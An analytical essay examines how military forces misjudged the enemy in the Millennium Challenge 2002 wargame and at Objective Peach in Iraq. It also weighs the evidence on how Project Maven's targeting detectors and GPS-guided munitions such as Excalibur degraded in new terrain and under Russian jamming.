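Nobody corrected the figures publicly until 16 September, 98 days after the bombing stopped, which was longer than the war had lasted. During the war there had been little reason to doubt the tally. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a chart, shown by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on which kills of mobile targets stayed nearly flat and then shot up as the weather cleared and more aircraft arrived. Real success could easily produce that curve, but it would also have risen if the aircraft were hitting dummies, because more aircraft in clear weather hit more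 of those too.

### Millennium Challenge and the silent enemy

Three years later, the Pentagon had a chance to study an uncooperative enemy without a war. Congress had ordered a military exercise, Millennium Challenge, which ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost about $250 million. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 troops took part at 25 locations. Some operated real ships, aircraft and vehicles, and others fought inside a simulation that linked 42 computer models. In the scenario, set in 2007, the American side (Blue) confronted a renegade general (Red) who controlled the south of a Gulf state and had seized some disputed islands.

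The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) described the purpose of Millennium Challenge 2002 as testing new concepts of network-centric warfare. The most relevant here is operational net assessment, in which staff gathered what many agencies knew about the enemy into a database that treated him as a system of connected parts, so that planners could predict how acting on one part would affect the others. Critics had doubted early on that such concepts were ready. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* recounts that independent analysts recommended scrapping three of them after smaller trials, and that the command got rid of the analysts.

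Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He gave his own account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it, according to the Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

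Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept radio, mobile phones and satellite calls, as the Americans had done since 1990. He sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his control towers used flashing lights instead of radio to get aircraft moving. He also gave broad orders in advance to commanders who had known each other for years, so that they needed to talk less. He called this being "in command and out of control". It was close to the self-synchronisation that the network's supporters wanted, but it used very little networking.

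Blue's sensors measured radio and telephone traffic, but Red had moved the important traffic elsewhere. According to Van Riper, Blue's database described how Red would communicate. Yet the intelligence cell that worked out the effects of Blue's attacks assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain communications sites, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. The cell dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on Red's methods.

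Using couriers should have slowed Red's communications, but it isn't clear that it did. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018) is a blog post that is very sceptical of Van Riper. In a discussion under the post, the blogger mentions claims that the simulated messengers travelled as fast as radio, but says he can't tell whether the claims are true. If they are true, Red got the secrecy of couriers without the delay.

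### The first strike

Blue issued a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July, which told Red roughly when to expect an attack. Red's attempts to open talks failed, and Van Riper decided to strike first, with missiles launched from land, aircraft and ships so that they would arrive together. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft planned for the real attack, keeping them over land. Blue did not react, so the rehearsal also showed him that his preparations were not raising an alarm. The next morning he watched a second group of Blue's amphibious ships come through the straits, and attacked.

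On 15 July, twelve days before the deadline, Blue's analysts had written that Red's flights over water looked like practice for hitting an important American ship with air- and surface-launched weapons almost simultaneously. They were right, but nobody turned their observation into a warning that changed what the fleet did.

Most accounts say Blue lost 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships assessed the damage for the organisers. The game's controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

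General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed its experiments, gave their account at a September press conference, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan agreed that Red had sunk the fleet but blamed the simulation for much of it. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to the same positions. This put a fleet that would normally have stayed over the horizon in plain view of the shore. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because the model kept firing them at civilian aircraft and shipping.

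These serious faults make the loss of 16 ships poor evidence of what would happen to a real fleet. Van Riper's report does deal with another fault, which had prevented certain Blue missiles from shooting down air-launched ones. When the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the losses fell by one cruiser. But he doesn't seem to have recalculated the battle with the fleet further out and all its defences working, so nobody knows how many ships would have survived.

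Neither fault explains why Blue's staff didn't expect an attack. Cash, who could see both sides, said that the net assessment was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all" and had "obviously" failed. The controllers noticed before the strike that the staff had no idea it was coming. Blue's commander did suspect an attack, which Cash attributed to the hours the commander spent talking with other commanders over the new shared communications system. So those conversations were more useful than the network's database, although the commander's suspicion didn't save the ships. Cash added that the organisers had made the staff use new tools with old planning methods, so a better-prepared staff might have done better.

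### The restart and the script

The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended this by pointing out that the alternative was for everyone to sit idle for the remaining 13 days. He was right, because a restart keeps the first result and lets the players collect more. The rules that came with the restart are harder to defend, at least if the exercise was meant to test whether Blue could understand an enemy.

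Before the first strike, the controllers had already forbidden Red to mine the approaches to the Gulf or attack Blue's forces as they sailed in. They had also ruled out major Red attacks at night, for lack of staff. On 29 July they changed the night rules so that only Blue could start a fight on land. The same day, the exercise director began sending orders directly to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper wrote that from then on Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy.

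Messages attached to his account show that the controllers needed a safe corridor for aircraft and landing troops, so they listed which of Red's radars were transmitting. Red had to keep its radars on and absorb Blue's strikes. If the strikes didn't clear the way, the controllers would turn the radars off themselves. Red therefore couldn't refuse to transmit, which was how the Serbian crews had lasted as long as they did in 1999.

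Later, when Blue couldn't build up enough strength to take four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue failed to find Red's general with its own sensors after 1 August, and from 5 August the controllers supplied his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August. Blue also fired 67 more missile-defence rockets than the real Navy could have owned by 2007.

Some services still reported good results. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002) reports an Air Force general's claim that stealthy fighters and bombers had major success against advanced anti-aircraft missiles. Any successes against radars that were transmitting on orders are weak evidence of how well the aircraft would find crews who stay silent. Blue also made the opposite mistake to NATO's when assessing damage. On 30 July its planners were still worrying about long-range SA-20 missiles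 that, according to Van Riper, Blue had already destroyed.

Kernan denied fixing the outcome. He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise and hadn't known about the practical limits. The live forces had 17 days, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, commanders would have waited for chemical weapons to disperse or for air defences to weaken. The experiment left no time for this, so the controllers told Red not to use chemical weapons and cleared the way for the landing. Cash also objected that chemical attacks didn't fit the character the organisers had written for Red's general, but Van Riper disagreed.

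The defence is valid for some of what the organisers were testing, such as whether a commander could run operations from a C-17 aircraft. He kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders and lost contact for only about 15 minutes, while changing to a ship. Scripting the enemy doesn't affect that result, but it undermines any claim that Blue could find, predict or outpace an enemy who was trying to prevent it. The command admitted in its final report that the controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

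Despite their quarrel, Kernan, the general who ran the game, shared Van Riper's doubts about the parts that depended on predicting the enemy. Van Riper saw no evidence that net assessment had worked. Kernan called it a great idea but said that the tools for it didn't exist yet. He put forward only two of the four main concepts for approval, leaving out net assessment and effects-based operations, the plan to use military and other pressure together according to its predicted effects. A spokesman for the command nonetheless told reporters that the game had validated all the major concepts.

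### The bridge at Objective Peach

American and allied forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and reached the centre of Baghdad on 9 April. On 2 April Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone led an armoured battalion of about 1,000 soldiers towards a bridge that planners called Objective Peach, about 30 kilometres south-west of the city. It crossed the Euphrates, the last big natural obstacle before Baghdad. David Talbot's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (MIT Technology Review, 2004) gives the fullest account of what Marcone knew when he got there.

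*Communication Breakdown in Iraq* (2004) quotes him as saying that nobody could tell him how many troops, which units or what tanks were defending the most important piece of ground short of Baghdad. "There is zero information getting to me," he said. Iraqi troops ambushed his men several times on the approach to the bridge. After he took it, he received one useful piece of intelligence, that a single Iraqi brigade was moving towards him. But the force that attacked in the early hours of 3 April came from three brigades, with between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers and about 100 tanks and other vehicles.

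Headquarters further back had far more information, including from satellites, reconnaissance aircraft and intercepted communications, but much of it could not reach the front. Talbot describes a microwave system for sending images and other large files that worked only when its relays stood still and within sight of each other. The columns were driving too fast and too far for that. The 3rd Infantry Division, to which Marcone belonged, later wrote in a report reproduced by StrategyPage that a division must have its own drones at both division and brigade level.

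This is partly a case for more networking. If an officer at corps headquarters knew about three brigades, a better link would have solved Marcone's problem, and Marcone himself said that someone above him may have known. But the Iraqis had also worked to keep the Americans from knowing. They hid some of their armour from the air and managed to assemble a coordinated counterattack while the coalition controlled the sky. If headquarters had found only one brigade, then with a faster link Marcone would only have received that wrong count sooner.

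The Iraqis also gave misleading evidence at the bridge itself, perhaps unintentionally. Weapons and Warfare's *Objective Peach*, a popular history that needs some caution, places the battalion in defensive positions by five in the afternoon. For several hours the Iraqis made only small, scattered attacks. Marcone took these as a sign that they couldn't manage anything bigger, but they were looking for weak points while a tank brigade formed up behind them. He underestimated their strength for perhaps ten hours, until the counterattack.

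The Americans won the fight, and Baghdad fell six days later. Supporters of network-centric warfare cite the speed of the campaign as evidence, with some reason. A force much smaller than the one that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 took the whole country in about three weeks. Many of its vehicles carried satellite beacons that showed their positions on a shared map, so commanders could follow a fast and scattered advance without constant radio calls. The beacons greatly improved commanders' knowledge of friendly units, but not of the enemy.

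The Iraqi leadership was even less well informed. According to Weapons and Warfare, on the day Marcone took the bridge, Hamdani, the Iraqi general responsible for that front, returned to Baghdad to meet his superiors. They believed that the advance from the south was a diversion and that the main attack would come from the direction of Jordan. This fits Watts's point that friction is relative. It is hard to say how much of the speed came from the network, since the Americans also had better tanks, better training and control of the air, and much of the Iraqi army did not fight.

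Talbot attributes the result at the bridge to superior tactics and equipment. Marcone's tanks could withstand enemy fire and return it accurately in the dark, so his battalion survived even though it learned the size of the enemy force only on contact. A force with the thinner armour that McMaster warned about would have fared much worse.

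## Project Maven: a target detector moved to new places

In the years after the capture of Baghdad, American drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. A team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's data, according to Allen (2017). The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) reports that the military at times analysed as little as 4% of its drone video. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven to have software analyse some of the video.

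Marine colonel Drew Cukor ran the project until late 2021. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, says he believed that AI could pierce the fog of war. He also insisted on using barely tested software in real wars, because he thought it would never improve otherwise. Many people objected, but that use left some record of how the same kind of detector performed in desert, jungle and snow.

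### Labelling the pictures

In the project's founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work asked for software that would detect objects in drone video, classify them and alert analysts, starting with the campaign against Islamic State. The team began with 38 classes of object, according to the department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

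Commercial models could already identify objects in ordinary photographs, but drone images are taken from high above. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, early algorithms in Somalia in 2017 labelled clouds as flying school buses, and the next year in Afghanistan the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The team needed many correctly labelled drone images. A single algorithm might need 10,000, according to the same review.

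The military had several years of stored video, but Manson told The Wire China that the team couldn't use it with current systems. Cukor's staff had to persuade one unit after another to send new footage. Service members did the first labelling inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

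Bad labels harm both training and testing, because builders use labels to train the model and to score its answers. If one person labels pickups as cars and another labels them as trucks, the model learns from both, and the test will count some of its correct answers as errors.

By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. Allen explains that the model needed so many because it had to cope with different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. But even a million images would help the model detect objects in snow only if some of them showed snow, and most of Maven's early video came from the Middle East.

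### The detectors and the map

Maven's detectors searched each frame of video separately. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says this made the boxes on the screen flicker in the first trials in Somalia. If the threshold for drawing a box is 0.50 and a truck scores 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the next, its box appears and then vanishes, although the truck is still there. The software also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team later sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software.

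The detector's box shows where an object is in the picture, but a commander needs to know where it is on the ground. The team therefore connected the detectors to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that worked out map coordinates for each box.

The Maven Smart System, often called "Maven", is a platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. It puts many kinds of information on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. These include Maven's detectors, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly units. A user can click on a detected object, compare the aircraft and weapons within reach, and order a strike from the same screen. American forces used it heavily in the 2026 war on Iran.

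This is close to what supporters of network-centric warfare wanted in the 1990s, and it has made staff work much faster. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. But that comparison measures how efficiently people handle targets once they have them. The platform could merge all its feeds perfectly while a detector missed every tank in the picture. The whole system can also be more accurate than its detector, for example if radar finds tanks that the detector missed.

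### Where the figures come from

Nearly all the published accuracy figures for Maven come from Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. She gave some in a 2024 Bloomberg report, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises, and others in her book and in interviews about it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

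| Place and time | Reported figure | Traced to |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Manson's book, as reviewed by Kraus |
| Afghanistan, before the 2021 withdrawal | About 70% success | Manson's book, as reviewed in *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, date not given | 30% or lower | The same review, and Manson's interview with The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10% to 30% | Manson's interview with The Wire China |
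| 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | About 60% for the algorithm, 84% for people | Manson's Bloomberg report, as summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

None of these accounts says whether success meant recall (the share of real objects found) or precision (the share of detections that were right), and the two can differ a lot. This matters when reading the Pentagon's own early figures. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that in a December 2017 trial overseen by the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, rising to about 80% after six updates in about eight days.

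That may be compatible with a detector that was wrong more than half the time. Suppose the detector finds 80 of 100 real objects and also marks 100 rocks and bushes. It has found 80% of the objects, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong. The general could truthfully report the first number while the analysts complained about the second. The two accounts may also describe different trials, since Government Executive places its trial in the Middle East and Kraus places the first deployment in Somalia.

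No one has published how many objects were in each test, who decided the right answers, or whether calling a truck a tank counted as an error. A score of 30% on 50 objects has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, while on 5,000 objects the margin is only about one point. Even with 50 objects in each country, a fall from 70% to 30% would be much too big for chance to explain. It could still be partly due to a harder test, for example if the Philippine test required more exact labels.

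The reviews and interviews all repeat one reporter's findings, so they don't confirm each other. Probasco's team, however, did its own interviews with members of the 18th Airborne Corps and with contractors. Soldiers told the team they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed, and that developers had then improved it. Shanahan also said in 2017 that the software was used in surroundings unlike those in its training video, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The claim that the software did worse in new conditions is therefore well supported, but the exact percentages depend on Manson's sources.

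### Jungle, snow and missing turrets

In Afghanistan the detectors had mostly been used on images of people against dusty yellow ground, while in the Philippines the background was thick green jungle. Manson said the objects were different too. A model trained over desert can do well by marking dark shapes on a pale surface. Reliance on that contrast would explain much of the collapse in performance, though nobody has published an analysis of the errors.

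People also find it harder to spot someone in a jungle. To tell whether the model was failing or the scene was simply harder, the team would have had to test human analysts on the same Philippine video. Manson told The Wire China that the team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no such human baseline.

According to the 18th Airborne Corps figures, people were right 84% of the time and the algorithm 60%, which would mean the algorithm made two and a half times as many errors. According to the summary of the Bloomberg report, Maven's training data leaned towards deserts and its success rate fell elsewhere. The summary leaves out whether the people and the algorithm saw the same pictures and how long the people had to look.

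The detector's main advantage is speed. American forces were once about to launch a drone strike when a shepherd walked into view, and the analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it marked him in less than a second. In Somalia, during a live raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. These are selected successes, and nobody has said how often Maven missed a person whom an analyst saw. But a detector that is often wrong can still be useful if somebody checks what it reports.

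Checking Maven's detections takes work, though. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections in every square kilometre it searched. The battlefield that Admiral Owens had hoped to watch, 200 miles on a side, covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so at that rate it would contain about a million false detections. If an analyst needed ten seconds to dismiss each one, a single pass over the area would take nearly 2,800 hours. The actual rate must vary with the terrain, and staff can search the most important areas first, but they are still under pressure to hurry. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

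Moving Maven to Ukraine was harder than moving it to the Philippines, and the stakes were higher. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Germany to help the Ukrainians find Russian forces. Maven's detectors had learned mainly from data on wars against insurgents, who had few tanks. In Ukraine they had to find tanks, often in snow, and their scores dropped to between 10% and 30%.

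The detectors also couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks whose turrets had been blown off. This made them useless for damage assessment, which had caused trouble in Kosovo. The army may waste another missile on a wreck if a detector labels it as a working tank, and staff can't use a detector to confirm a kill if it misses wrecks altogether. A person who has never seen a tank without its turret can usually work out what happened to it, but Maven's detectors couldn't, apparently because their builders had given them few pictures of wrecks.

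### Retraining for Ukraine

The Americans fixed much of this quickly. They ordered more satellite images, including pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and sent them back to the United States. According to *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), staff rang Microsoft and Amazon to ask for better algorithms, which the companies retrained overnight. Manson says the detection scores then started to rise again, but she doesn't give a figure for the increase.

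In 2021 and 2022 the team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine. This probably helped, but choosing a few winners from so many models also inflates their test scores. If all 1,500 had a true accuracy of 30% and the team tested each one on 100 objects, the best 24 would average a little over 40% by luck alone. The real algorithms must have differed in quality and in what they were built to find, so some of the gain was surely real. To find out how much, the team would have needed to test the chosen algorithms on new pictures.

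By May 2022 the corps was regularly passing what it called "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. These often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans avoided the word "target" because they didn't want to seem to be fighting Russia directly. They passed on 70 points of interest on some days, and 267 on the record day.

That record is good evidence that the system had become useful, since the Ukrainians kept acting on what they received. It is much weaker evidence about the detectors, because the Smart System combined their output with other intelligence, and the number includes all the points the Americans passed on, whether or not they turned out to be real. NATO's count of Serbian tanks shows how far a reported count can differ from the real one.

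The retraining lag is the time from a change in the enemy's forces or behaviour to the fielding of a model that copes with it. Training may take only a night, but people first have to notice the problem, collect new pictures and label them, and they should test the result afterwards. Probasco describes a normal development cycle of 90 days at the 18th Airborne Corps, with exercises to test each new version. Work during the 2022 crisis went faster, though the corps still needed until May to get the whole operation running well. Manson points out that such a delay matters most in the opening days of a war.

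Conditions for retraining in 2022 were also unusually good. The Russians had lined up their tanks on a road, where satellites could photograph them repeatedly. The people retraining the models worked in safety, with help from some of the world's largest computing companies. They had to adjust the models for snow, which doesn't change in response to a better detector. Ukrainian drone developers work much closer to the fighting and have had to retrain their models as the enemy adapts to them.

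### Right 25% of the time, 90% confident

In Ukraine the Americans could tell that the detectors were failing because people looked at the pictures and found tanks that the software had missed. A drop in the model's own confidence on unfamiliar data would be a more convenient warning, but in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which the confidence didn't drop.

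*Defense One*'s *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that first received data from a sensor searching at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile. It was then given data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost straight above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the test doesn't show which change did the most harm. Simpson gave only round figures and didn't say how many missiles were in the test.

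A well-calibrated program with the same accuracy would have reported about 25% confidence. Its user would expect about 25 of every 100 detections to be right and could send another drone to look before firing. A user who trusted the 90% figure and fired at all 100 would expect ten mistakes but make 75.

Overconfidence also makes other evidence less useful, which matters a great deal on a platform that merges many feeds. Suppose a radar gives a reading that is three times as likely for a harmless truck as for a missile launcher. The standard way to combine this with the picture is to multiply the picture's odds of a launcher by one third. If the true chance of a launcher based on the picture is 25%, the odds are 1 to 3, and the radar reading lowers them to 1 to 9, or 10%. An officer would probably hold fire. But if the detector reports 90% confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1, and the same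 reading lowers them only to 3 to 1, or 75%, when the correct figure is 10%.

A detector that gives every object the same 25% confidence can be well calibrated, but the user still won't know which objects are launchers. Finding out that a detector has failed takes far fewer labelled images than repairing it. With 100 labelled examples from the new sensor, the testers could have measured an accuracy of 25% to within about nine percentage points, while training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 images. A unit arriving in a new country could therefore label a small sample and ignore the confidence figures until it had checked them against that sample.

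### Chinese ships

Even a small sample can be hard to get. Developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every side, but nobody can do this with Russian or Chinese missiles. In 2023 Maven's team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them, in preparation for a possible war over Taiwan.

Some of the obstacles came from within the American military. When the team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy eventually agreed to share such data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources such as port cameras, infrared sensors and buoys. In the summer of 2025, the team showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer.

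Manson told Bateman that the algorithms could "sometimes" do this, and told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. One successful demonstration doesn't show how often they fail. Some of the drone boats have only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can make the algorithm lose track of a ship. Putting Maven's algorithms on other companies' drones was also difficult, partly because those companies preferred their own software, which Manson understood to be built on much less data.

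Officials told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea, where a missile that misses usually hits water, than in a city. That is reasonable where civilian ships have had time to leave. But friendly ships in the same waters could still be at risk, because a detector that confuses two kinds of destroyer may also mistake a friendly ship for an enemy one.

Most of the changes that defeated Maven's detectors, such as the Philippine jungle, the Ukrainian snow and turrets lost to battle damage, were not meant to fool them. The insurgents in Somalia and Afghanistan hid from drones, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they tailored their hiding to Maven's algorithms. The detectors still lost more than half their accuracy, and an enemy who learned which conditions caused this could try to reproduce them.

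China would have time to prepare. One American defence official says his side constantly watches the Chinese military to collect training data, and the Chinese can assume this. They could practise data denial, which means preventing an enemy from collecting the examples it needs to train, test or update a model. For instance, they might keep new paint schemes, deck covers or decoy boats out of sight until a war began. This might not work very well, because a destroyer is harder to disguise or hide than a tank. But if it did, the Americans would need new pictures at the start of the war, when the Chinese would be trying to jam or shoot down whatever was sent to take them.

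## Ukraine: jamming, decoys, painted trucks and retraining

In Ukraine, Russian forces have jammed, hidden from and deceived the weapons that Ukraine builds or receives from the West, and engineers on the Ukrainian side have kept changing them in response. One of the clearest Russian successes was against the American Excalibur artillery shell, which uses no machine learning. The Russians interfered with the satellite signals it relied on, its accuracy collapsed within months, and fixing it has taken years. Ukrainian drones that steer by camera later got round much of the jamming, but they gave the Russians a reason to change how their trucks look.

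### A shell that lost its signal

Excalibur is a 155 mm shell that costs up to $100,000 and steers itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. In flight it estimates its position from its own movements and uses GPS satellite signals to correct the errors that build up. According to Kyiv Post, noise jamming drowns out the satellite signals and leaves the shell with only its own estimate, while spoofing sends false signals that lead it off course. The real signals are weak, so a stronger transmitter can override them. Excalibur dates from the 1990s, and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says in Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024) that small, capable spoofers have existed for only about ten years.

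In May 2024 two American newspapers reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of such weapons. The New York Times reporter saw one of two reports and heard only a description of the other, according to the version of the story in the Japan Times (2024). Researchers had collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits fell from 55% in January 2023 to 7% in July and 6% in August, according to Online.UA's summary of the same story, *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. The Washington Post's story, reprinted in the Sun Journal, gives compatible figures of more than 50% early in 2023 and less than 10% some months later.

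Other accounts start from 70%. In his written testimony to Congress, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) put the hit rate at 70% when Ukraine first used the shells and 6% after six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the British think tank RUSI. Ukraine began firing Excalibur in 2022, before the sample of 3,000 shells begins, so 70% at first and 55% by January could both be right. The six weeks are harder to reconcile with a decline that took from January to the summer, although accuracy might have collapsed that fast in one sector after jammers arrived. In his spoken testimony, according to Defense One, Patt said the fall had taken "a few months".

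The final figure of 6% is also less certain than it looks. According to the Ukrainian assessment, crews fired far fewer shells towards the end, and nobody saw where many of them landed. If analysts count every unobserved shell as a miss, the hit rate will be too low. For example, if a crew fires 100 shells, sees 20 of them land and counts six hits, the hit rate is 6% of the shells fired but 30% of those observed. The news reports don't make clear how the analysts handled this, or how many shells the August figure covers. If it covers only 50 shells, with three hits, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

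The cost figures don't quite match the hit rates either. The New York Times reported that the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August. At $100,000 a shell, $1.9 million per hit means one hit in 19 shells, or about 5%, which fits the reported hit rate. But $300,000 means one hit in three, well short of the reported 55%. The analysts may have used a different price or included other costs. Even a fall from one in three to one in 19 would be very large.

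### Other causes, and the repairs

Kyiv Post suggests several causes besides jamming. Crews may have entered the wrong coordinates for the target, or the wrong height, which matters nearly as much. The shells also need slow calculations and programming before firing, and some crews may have skipped steps. Nobody has published how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. These problems could lower the hit rate in any month, but they would have had to get much worse between January and August to explain most of the fall. Some guided shells from other countries also became less effective even though they did not use GPS, which is harder to reconcile with the jamming explanation. The Ukrainian officials could not explain why. Jamming was probably the main cause of Excalibur's decline, but it may not have been the only one.

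The story of JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, supports this. Ukraine received it in February 2023, and its hit rate dropped within weeks as the Russians discovered that it did not resist jamming. Some bombs missed by three-quarters of a mile. An improved guidance system arrived in May, but the Russians stepped up their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Still, the hit rate was above 60% for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs.

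Even within one war, a small change in how a weapon is used can make its past record a poor guide to its performance. According to the Ukrainian assessment, nearly 90% of GBU-39 bombs hit their targets when aircraft dropped them. The Americans then adapted the bomb for ground launch, and Ukrainian officials found that version ineffective. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, blamed jamming, among other tactical and logistical problems, for the failure of a weapon he didn't name. Experts identified it as the ground-launched GBU-39.

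Excalibur was not fixed as quickly as JDAM. Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using it by the time the United States stopped supplying it in late 2023. To keep using other weapons, the Ukrainians, among other things, destroyed known jammers with drones before firing rockets. They also asked for unguided cluster rockets, which jamming can't affect. British Storm Shadow missiles were less affected by jamming because they have two other ways to navigate besides GPS, including a stored map of the terrain along their route.

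The longer-term repairs are slow because they involve hardware. Wilson's *U.S. Army partnerships bring critical Assured PNT capabilities to American soldiers* (2025) reported that the Army was upgrading Excalibur for use under jamming and had received about 27,000 receivers for M-code, a protected military GPS signal, in the previous financial year. But the Army still had more than 300,000 older receivers, which would take about 11 years to replace at that rate. It is also paying for work on a new long-range shell meant to stay accurate without GPS. One contract was announced on 12 June 2026 (Army Recognition, *U.S. Army Tests General Atomics 155mm ERAP*, 2026). The target for first use is fiscal 2030 (Army Times, *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round*), about seven years after Excalibur's hit rate collapsed.

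### Steering the last stretch by camera

Jamming was also a problem for Ukraine's small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones. The pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera, and jamming can cut off that control. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or post. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and without a pilot for that long it will probably miss.

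Machine vision lets the drone fly this last stretch by itself. In a system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, and a red box appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck from frame to frame while another controlled the flight. Neither needed the radio link, so a jammer on the truck would have had little effect as long as the pilot selected the truck from outside the jammer's range. The module, which includes a camera and a small computer, costs about $50 to $100.

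CSIS estimates that such systems raise the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and reports that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two estimates are consistent, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per success and a 75% rate means about one and a third. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is true only if the unaided rate was near 20%. If it was 10%, the improvement is at least sevenfold.

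The estimate comes from interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. CSIS doesn't say how many flights there were or whether the two groups of drones attacked similar targets in similar conditions. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without machine vision, so if units gave the new drones to their best pilots, some of the gain would come from the pilots. Success meant hitting within a "reasonable radius" of the aiming point, so a drone that hit a tank's thick front armour could count as a success without destroying the tank.

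The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was much more cautious, finding in June 2025 that neither side had used drones with AI on a large scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". His drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of about one kilometre in combat, so the two accounts probably describe different cameras and software.

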